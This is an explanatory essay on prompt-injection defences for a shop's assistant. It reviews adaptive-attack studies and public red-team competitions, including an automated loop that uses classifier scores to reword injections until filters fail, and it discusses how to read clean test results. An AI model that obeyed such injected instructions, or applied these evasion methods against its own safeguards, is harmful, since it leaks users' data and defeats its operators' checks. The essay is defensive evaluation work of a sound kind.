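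Supporters of filters claim that several layers of checks make successful attacks rare and difficult. Critics claim that a filter tested only on known attacks will fail once an attacker adapts to it. Both can be right about the same filter, because supporters look at how often attempts succeed, while critics ask whether a persistent attacker will eventually succeed.

### Twelve published defences

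The critics' main evidence is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden content from a model. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

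The automated attack on agents ran in a loop. A language model wrote candidate injections, a program tried them on the defended system, and a second model scored how close each came to the attacker's goal. The first model then used earlier attempts and their scores to write new injections, up to 800 queries per scenario. When the defence was a classifier, the attacker also received the classifier's score, which showed whether a new wording looked more or less suspicious.

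The table shows results for agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard injection supplied with the AgentDojo benchmark. Both success rates are shares of scenarios, and the last column excludes scenarios that the adaptive attack never broke.

| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
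| None | 74.2% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Prompt Guard | 72.2% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 58.8% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| ProtectAI | 39.2% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39.2% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard did best, stopping every fixed attack and about three in ten adaptive ones, and more than tripling the number of queries an attacker needed. But with PIGuard, the agent completed only about half as many harmless tasks as it did without a filter. Prompt Guard hardly affected harmless tasks but gave little protection.

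Hiding the classifier's scores from attackers would not have saved the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who weren't told that a defence might be in place but could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated attack tried, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the automated attack succeeded in 69%. The best individual to try all 29 succeeded in 75%, so a single attacker is less dangerous than many attackers together.

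### Why fixed test sets flatter a defence

When a filter blocks an attack from a fixed list, the test moves on, whereas a real attacker would reword the attack and try again. The test's result therefore depends heavily on how closely the list resembles the examples used to build the filter. For instance, Shire and Kim's classifier caught nearly all attacks from the same sources as its training data.

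Old attacks can also make a filter look effective when the model itself is resisting them. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so any filter added to that model would have had a perfect score. The adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios against the undefended model, and in 49% after PIGuard was added.

Many of the successful adaptive attacks contained nothing obviously hostile, whereas stock attacks tend to be recognisable. They presented the attacker's request as company policy or as a step needed to finish the user's task. A filter strict enough to catch a planted ticket about a new refund policy would probably also block genuine notes about shop policy.

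*Beyond Pattern Matching* cites an earlier study by Zhan and colleagues, in which adaptive attacks broke all eight defences tested, with success rates above 50%. *PIArena* (2026) found that defences which worked on one benchmark often failed on others, and that an attack which learned from feedback was more effective than fixed templates against nearly all the defences.

Researchers who propose new defences have started to test them against adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) used six such attacks, but on only 40 cases, compared with 560 in its full AgentDojo set. Adaptive tests are expensive because each case can take many queries.

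### One attempt or a hundred

The largest public test took place in March and April 2025, when the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute invited people to attack 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000, or about 3.4%, succeeded. Participants still made every model break its rules in every type of task they targeted.

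The paper's average success rate is 12.7% because it is calculated per user session instead of per attempt. For breaches of confidentiality, the rate was 7.8% when participants typed the attack themselves and 29.8% when they planted it in material the agent read. The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks. One attack per task broke between 20% and 60% of the tasks, depending on the model, and ten attacks per task broke close to 100% for most models.

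If each attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.5%, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because some tasks are much harder than others and an attacker may repeat the same mistake. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. The shop therefore can't calculate a persistent attacker's chance of success from a single-attempt rate, and somebody has to measure that chance at several numbers of attempts.

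Gray Swan's next competition was harder because the agent's final answer also had to hide the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of ways to attack.

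### Newer models and layered safeguards

Models have improved a good deal since then. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports test results with and without extra safeguards. In the coding and computer-use tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario. The browser test used attacks by professional testers, with ten attempts at each scenario. All figures below are for models using extended reasoning.

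| Test | Model | Successful attempts, no extra safeguards | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
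| Browser | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Browser | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

In the coding test, Opus 5 without safeguards resisted more than 99% of the 8,000 attempts, but at least one attempt succeeded in about a third of the scenarios.

The best evidence for layered filters comes from the browser tests of Mythos 5. Attacks broke more than half of the scenarios without safeguards and none with them, so the protection came from the safeguards and not the model. One layer checks incoming text, and another checks the actions the model tries to take. The coding and computer-use tests used only the first layer. In the computer-use test of Opus 4.8, that layer reduced the share of successful attempts but not the number of scenarios broken.

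Anthropic was testing its own products, and these attackers were less adaptive than the critics would want. In the coding test, the attacker had practised on earlier models and applied what it learned to the new ones. The card describes attackers who refine their methods by interacting with the model, but doesn't state whether the browser testers could also practise against the safeguards. Ten attempts per scenario is also fewer than PIGuard's median of 46.

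The improvement between generations seems real, though its size is uncertain. VentureBeat reported the equivalent figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When that model controlled a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios. If the test was the same, the number of scenarios in which attackers succeeded without safeguards fell from 11 to one in about five months, but the attacker may have changed too.

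On a fixed set of 1,130 strong attacks, Anthropic reported that the chance of a success within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A shop could gain more by changing its model than by adding some of the filters in the 2025 study. The shop would still need to test the new model with its own tools and data.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is optimistic about the browser result, but cites OpenAI's statement in December that the problem may never be fully solved.

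### Stronger attackers

Better models also make better attackers. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) accept that newer models resist almost all fixed attacks and that human testers are finding fewer weaknesses. The researchers therefore built an attacker from 16 AI agents that worked in teams, shared notes and looked at each other's best attempts. Together the agents could send 320 queries per scenario.

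An attack succeeded if the target made one particular tool call unrelated to the user's request. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack by three weaker Gemini models within 150 queries. When Argon was also the attacker, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries and 34% within 320. Within 320 queries, it succeeded in 90% of scenarios against the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash and 99% against three open-weight models.

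Argon also did better with experience. In one comparison, it attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash without any stock strategies and succeeded in 65% of scenarios within 150 queries. When it could save what had worked and reuse it in later scenarios, it succeeded in 95%. A test that makes the attacker start afresh each time may therefore understate the risk from someone who has attacked many similar systems.

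These results concern the models alone, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's external filters for the main tests. They also chose harmless goals, which a model has less reason to refuse than an obvious theft. They ran one small test with the filters on, using AgentDojo's malicious goals, the older Gemini 3.6 Flash as the target and a weaker attacker. The attack succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries. This test differed from the main ones in so many ways that the low figure can't be attributed to the filters.

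The study weakens the argument that the shop can wait for the next model to resist injections, because attackers can use that model too.

### What an attack costs

A filter can be useful even if it only makes attacks harder. Google DeepMind (2025) sets this as its goal for Gemini and accepts that no model is completely immune. In the 2025 tests, the filters raised the median number of queries from 13 to between 21 and 46, which is a small obstacle for a program that sends queries automatically.

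The number matters more if failed attempts have consequences. Suppose each message from a fraudster has a 0.5% chance of extracting the secret and a 5% chance of getting his account suspended. He continues until one of these happens. His chance of success is

0.5 / (0.5 + 5) = 1/11, or about 9%

Without suspension, 200 messages would have given him a 63% chance. With it, he needs eight accounts for a better-than-even chance, and each requires a purchase from the shop. That might be enough to protect a £40 refund limit, but it wouldn't protect a customer list worth thousands of pounds.

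The calculation assumes that the attacker has to practise on the shop's system. Someone planning to attack Copilot by email can buy a subscription and practise on his own mailbox, where Microsoft may have trouble telling him from an honest customer. If a shop uses a freely available detector, an attacker can download a copy and practise on that. Attacks also transfer between systems. Dziemian and colleagues found general strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models.

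The studies behind these numbers disagree mainly about how much knowledge to allow the attacker. Anthropic calls its tests deliberately permissive, since a real attacker usually doesn't know the target system and risks detection with every attempt. Dziemian and colleagues likewise treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Nasr and colleagues follow the older security convention of assuming that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. That convention suits a product anyone can buy, but it is harsher on a shop's private assistant that checks accounts and holds little of value to an attacker. Still, the shop can't be sure its design will stay private.

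Many leaks happen without an adaptive attacker, as when an honest question brings up a stranger's address. Nasr and colleagues themselves say that detectors have practical value against unsophisticated attacks. A filter that stops accidental leaks and copied attacks may prevent most of the leaks the shop would ever have.

### Layers, and a filter that held

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 1%. An adaptive attacker looks for attacks within that 1%. Nasr and colleagues found that combining detectors didn't solve the problem, perhaps because similar classifiers, trained on similar examples, miss the same attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* therefore recommends signals that work in different ways, especially ones an attacker can't easily alter, such as where a text came from. The argument is reasonable, and the browser results fit it,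 but they don't show how long the protection would last against someone who could study both layers.

Output filters that run in application code have done much better against an adaptive attacker. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences with an automated attacker that learned over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all leaked every secret planted in them, the first two within ten rounds. But when application code checked each reply before sending it, none of 15,000 attacks produced a leak.

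This study measured disclosure directly, whereas most of the others counted hijacked actions. It shows that the critics overstate their case if they mean every kind of filter. The result would be less reassuring for a secret that remains harmful when paraphrased, such as the shop's recall memo. An automated test could miss such a leak if it checked only for the original wording.

### What the evidence settles

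The adaptive tests support OWASP's 2026 advice, as Infosecurity Magazine reports it, to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary. Even the most resistant models sometimes failed when they were the only defence, and the classifiers in the 2025 study failed often. For the shop, following the advice means setting the assistant's permissions as if there were no filters, then adding filters for leaks that permissions can't prevent.

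A low success rate for known attacks is poor evidence that a system is safe against an attacker who adapts. Newer models and layered safeguards can still greatly reduce the share of attempts that succeed. Neither the critics nor the defenders of filters have shown how well layered filters work against an attacker who knows about them but sees only the system's replies and loses his account when caught. It is also unclear whether models are improving faster than the attacks that other models can write.

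An experiment could show whether filters hold against an attacker who adapts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a similar test for controls outside the model. The attacker in this test knows the rules, tries to forge the labels that mark where data came from, and tries to trick people into approving actions. The test records how much useful work the agent still does and how often it asks for approval.

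To test the filters, researchers could build four copies of the shop's assistant: one without filters, one with input classifiers, one with an output check and one with both. They would set every filter to the same low false-alarm rate and leave it unchanged. Teams of attackers with equal budgets would try to obtain the Quillfeather Row address and the contents of the recall memo. Some teams would see the filters' scores, others only the replies, and a third group would also lose their accounts when caught. The researchers would record the share of teams that succeeded after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, and how much of the budget each success used.

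If the full set of filters stopped nearly all the teams that could lose their accounts, but few of those that saw the scores, the defenders would be right about private systems like the shop's, and the critics would be right about products that anyone can buy and practise on. If most teams succeeded easily under all three conditions, the shop would have little reason to rely on its filters against a determined attacker.

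## What a test that finds no leak proves

If the shop's testers send all their attacks, search the logs and find no canary where it shouldn't be, the shop still can't conclude that its assistant doesn't leak. The testers tried only some of the possible attacks, each a limited number of times, and may have overlooked a leak in the replies.

### Standard cases and open-ended testing

Testers who favour standard cases want results that other people can check. If two suppliers run the same 200 attacks, the shop can compare their assistants. If the shop runs the attacks before and after a change, it can see what the change did. An auditor can also read the list of attacks and notice what is missing, which is much harder when an expert has improvised. OWASP supports this approach by giving each test in its AI Testing Guide a fixed identifier. In its AI Exchange, it also asks testers of AI agents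 to set minimum coverage in advance, including which layers they will test, how deeply and with how many attacks.

Testers who favour open-ended work reply that attackers don't follow a list. IMDA compares a benchmark to an exam and considers it good at covering anticipated risks, but recommends red teaming for unanticipated weaknesses and long conversations. OWASP also acknowledges the limits of standard attacks and calls adapting them to an application "a creative process". In its advice on evasion, where an attacker's input makes a model do its task wrongly, it warns that testing tools often reproduce published attacks and may not protect against new ones.

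One of IMDA's case studies concerns CheckMate, a volunteer-run WhatsApp service that checks suspected scams. Advai, a company that tests AI systems, tested it with public collections of attacks, including 300 samples from one and 100 from another. It then added 386 prompts that people had written for this service. IMDA concludes that the tailored attacks were essential for finding weaknesses particular to CheckMate, but it gives no success rates, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

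If a run of standard cases finds no leak, it shows that those attacks failed. The result of an open-ended test also depends on who did the testing and how long they had, so finding no leak is hard to interpret unless the report states the testers' skill and budget. In its evasion guidance, OWASP advises testers to keep searching until they have put in as much effort as the relevant attacker would be able and willing to. For the shop, that might mean an evening trying to extract the £40 refund limit and several weeks trying to extract the customer list.

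### No leaks in 100 attempts

A model's replies vary, so an attack can fail 99 times and work on the hundredth. If each attempt has the same chance p of causing a leak, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no leak in n attempts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the leak rate at which a test would find no leak only 5% of the time. For 100 attempts, (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. If the true rate were 3% or more, a test of this size would find a leak at least 95% of the time. This doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 3%.

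| Attempts, all without a leak | 95% upper limit on the leak rate | Chance of this clean result if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 78% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 61% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 22% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.7% |

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of causing a leak, a tester who makes 100 attempts will usually find none, but an attacker who makes 1,000 has a 99.3% chance of causing at least one.

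IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. That may be enough to cover a topic, but 30 replies without a leak are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a leak rate of up to 9.5%. IMDA acknowledges that detecting rare failures takes far larger tests, but it underestimates how large. It says roughly 10,000 prompts are needed to detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence. The correct number is about 92,000, and 10,000 prompts would reveal such a failure only 63% of the time.

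Small rates also matter for accidental leaks. If the shop tests 1,000 ordinary questions and finds no leak, the upper limit on the leak rate is 0.3%. At that rate, an assistant that answers 10,000 messages a day could still leak information up to 30 times a day.

### When attempts aren't independent

Testers often reach 100 attempts by sending ten wordings ten times each. If success depends mostly on the wording, they have tested little more than ten cases. Even if those ten were a random sample, the upper limit on the share of possible wordings that work would be 26%. Repeats add even less if the application returns a stored answer, or if the developers set the model to give nearly the same reply each time.

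An adaptive attacker also breaks the assumption, by using each failure to choose a better next attempt. The chance of success then rises with each attempt, so the formula underestimates it. The PIGuard filter, for instance, stopped every stock injection but failed in most scenarios against an adaptive attack. A thousand clean attempts therefore put an upper bound on the leak rate only for attacks like those the testers sent. Another thousand clean attempts of the same kind would lower that bound, but it still wouldn't apply to other attacks.

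### When the judge is wrong

A judge can miss a real leak or count an invented secret as real, and misses matter most when a test reports no leaks. If the judge recognises a share s of leaks, solving (1 − ps)ⁿ = 0.05 for p gives the upper limit on the leak rate after n clean attempts. With 100 clean attempts, a judge that recognises only half of leaks raises the limit from about 3% to 6%. Testers can estimate s by giving the judge prepared replies that contain the canaries in various forms, including paraphrases.

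IMDA warns that language models used as judges can be inconsistent between runs and may favour longer answers. It advises having experts check a smaller sample, and notes that a bad score sometimes comes from a faulty judge rather than the application.

Having people check a sample of replies can also correct the measured leak rate. Suppose the judge flags 30 of 1,000 replies. People read all 30 and find 24 real leaks and six false alarms, in which the model invented an address. To look for leaks the judge missed, they also read 200 of the other 970 replies, chosen at random, and find two. The judge probably missed about ten leaks in all (970 × 2/200), so the corrected total is 34, or 3.4%. Because the sample is small, the judge could have missed as many as 35, which would bring the rate to 5.9%.

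### The OWASP list as an automated test

In *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, a master's thesis at the University of Washington, Jannawar (2026) turned much of OWASP's 2025 list into automated tests. The tests use 279 prompts from hacking competitions, an industry red-teaming contest and published research. A program sends the prompts to an application, and OpenAI's GPT-4o labels each reply as a success for the attacker, a possible success or no success.

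The prompts directly cover five of OWASP's ten entries, and a separate program tests usage limits. Jannawar says that two others, supply chain and poisoned training data, cannot be tested by sending prompts, and that any claim of full coverage by this method overstates what the tool can do. A supplier that claims to have "tested against the OWASP Top 10" should therefore list the entries it covered.

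Jannawar tested three versions of one assistant, all built on a locally hosted model. The first had a basic system prompt, and the second had a longer one with instructions to resist attacks. The third added a document search with deliberate gaps in its access control. The table counts possible successes as successes.

| Type of prompt | Number | Basic | Hardened | Hardened, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
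| Injection and jailbreaks | 85 | 69.4% | 28.2% | 15.3% |
| Sensitive data | 52 | 46.2% | 7.7% | 1.9% |
| Harmful or off-topic requests | 30 | 50.0% | 20.0% | Not run |
| Misinformation | 30 | 43.3% | 13.3% | 23.3% |
| Attacks on document search | 82 | Not applicable | Not applicable | 40.2% |

Overall, attacks succeeded with 111 of 197 prompts (56.3%) on the basic version and 38 of 197 (19.3%) on the hardened one. The thesis's main text gives 39.8% and 13.6% because those percentages are out of all 279 prompts, including the 82 that need a document search. The main text also describes some of its results as expected, although according to the appendix they come from the test files.

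Better instructions seem to have helped, but the assistant resisted injections better with search than without it. Retrieved text may have changed the model's behaviour, or the difference may be chance. The thesis doesn't report repeated runs that would distinguish the two.

The document search shows how a clean result can mislead. Jannawar planted ten canaries in restricted documents and recovered four of them with 20 prompts. The other six may have been just as exposed. A tester who had planted only those six would have reported no leak, even though the search had known gaps in its permissions.

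A second program took ten jailbreak prompts and had a language model rewrite them over several generations, keeping the versions that scored best. It reached its success threshold on all three assistants within five generations. Jannawar concludes that evolved attacks can break systems that resist the whole fixed list, but no system in the thesis's tables did resist the whole list. Even the hardened assistant failed on 38 prompts. The program also ran only once per assistant, and its score relied on keywords and patterns, so an invented password might have raised it.

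Human reviewers checked GPT-4o's labels by reading 91 replies without seeing how it had labelled them. They agreed with 86 of the labels, or 94.5%. Jannawar reports that the judge never confused success with no success, but the thesis's table shows that reviewers changed two of 45 successes to no success. The 40 replies labelled "no success" matter more for a clean result, and among these the reviewers found no definite successes and one possible success. Because the sample was only 40 replies, the judge could still be missing successes in up to 7% of such cases. If that rate applied to the hardened assistant's 159 "no success" replies, about 11 successful attacks might have gone unnoticed, compared with the 34 that the judge labelled as successes.

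Jannawar also compared the automated tests with manual testing of the hardened assistant.

| | Automated | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | About 18 minutes | About 60 minutes |
| Time to first finding | About 3 minutes | About 12 minutes |
| OWASP entries reached, of the five covered | 5 | 3 |
| Successful findings | 34 | 16 |
| Findings the other method missed | 4 | 1 |

The automated tests were faster and broader, but their times don't include the work of building the prompt collection. The comparison covers one manual session, apparently by Jannawar, who already knew the collection. The finding counts are also inconsistent. If only four of the 34 automated findings and one of the 16 manual ones were unique to their method, the other 30 automated findings would have to match 15 manual ones. The larger numbers probably count successful prompts, while the smaller ones count distinct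 weaknesses.

An hour of manual testing found something the program missed. The comparison supports using programs for known attacks and people for the rest, but it is too small to show how many experts or hours would replace a given number of automated attempts. Jannawar also expects attacks to succeed less often on commercial systems with several layers of defence than they did here.

### Why results expire

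IMDA calls tests before deployment "a snapshot". The shop's supplier may update the model, a manager may rewrite the refund rules in the system prompt, or developers may connect the assistant to the warehouse database. After any of these changes, the earlier results are for a system the shop no longer runs. If 100 attempts on each of ten releases found no leak, the shop can't count them as 1,000 attempts on the current release.

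A test that finds no leak loses value over time even if the application stays the same, because attackers learn new methods. OWASP therefore advises testers to update their attacks as well as rerun them.

IMDA recommends repeating the original tests after significant changes, such as a new model, system prompt or integration. A smaller selection can be enough for scheduled reviews. User complaints may reveal topics that need new tests. Jannawar would run the tests before release whenever the prompt, the model or the searchable documents change. Rerunning the tests for every document change is impractical for the shop, which receives new tickets every hour. It could instead test each new kind of data source before connecting it, then check regularly that new tickets receive the right permissions.

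The shop should withhold some test attacks from its developers. If they see the whole list, they may fix only those exact wordings, and a clean result on the next test would not show that the system resists other attacks. The testers also need to protect their records. Jannawar points out that logs of successful attacks would give a thief methods that have already worked against the system.

### What an access test can establish

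*Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026), an article from the security consultancy NVISO, argues that methods built for deterministic software fail on AI. That is a fair criticism of tests on the model, but much of the application around it is deterministic.

In the shop's example finding about leaked addresses, the retest produced no leaks in 40 attempts. That result alone is compatible with a leak rate of up to 7%. The repaired order lookup also refused direct requests for another customer's record, which was better evidence. If the lookup always makes the same decision on the same request while the permissions stay unchanged, repeating the request hundreds of times adds no evidence.

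Testers can spend the time covering different cases. Three kinds of user and four kinds of record make 12 combinations, and the shop can write down beforehand whether each should be allowed. The testers try all 12 by every route to the data, including the chat tool, the document search and the store of saved answers. They also read the code to confirm that no route skips the permission check.

If an access-control rule is correct and every route to the data enforces it, testers can conclude that it will block unauthorised requests nobody tried, including any that a manipulated model might write. Reading the model's system prompt doesn't let them draw a comparable conclusion about its replies.

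The conclusion applies only to the records and routes the testers checked, and it doesn't cover indirect injection. OWASP warns that many document search failures come from faults such as permissions that don't carry over to the index, which red teaming through prompts alone won't catch. The 12 checks take seconds to run, so the shop can repeat them on every release and whenever permissions change.
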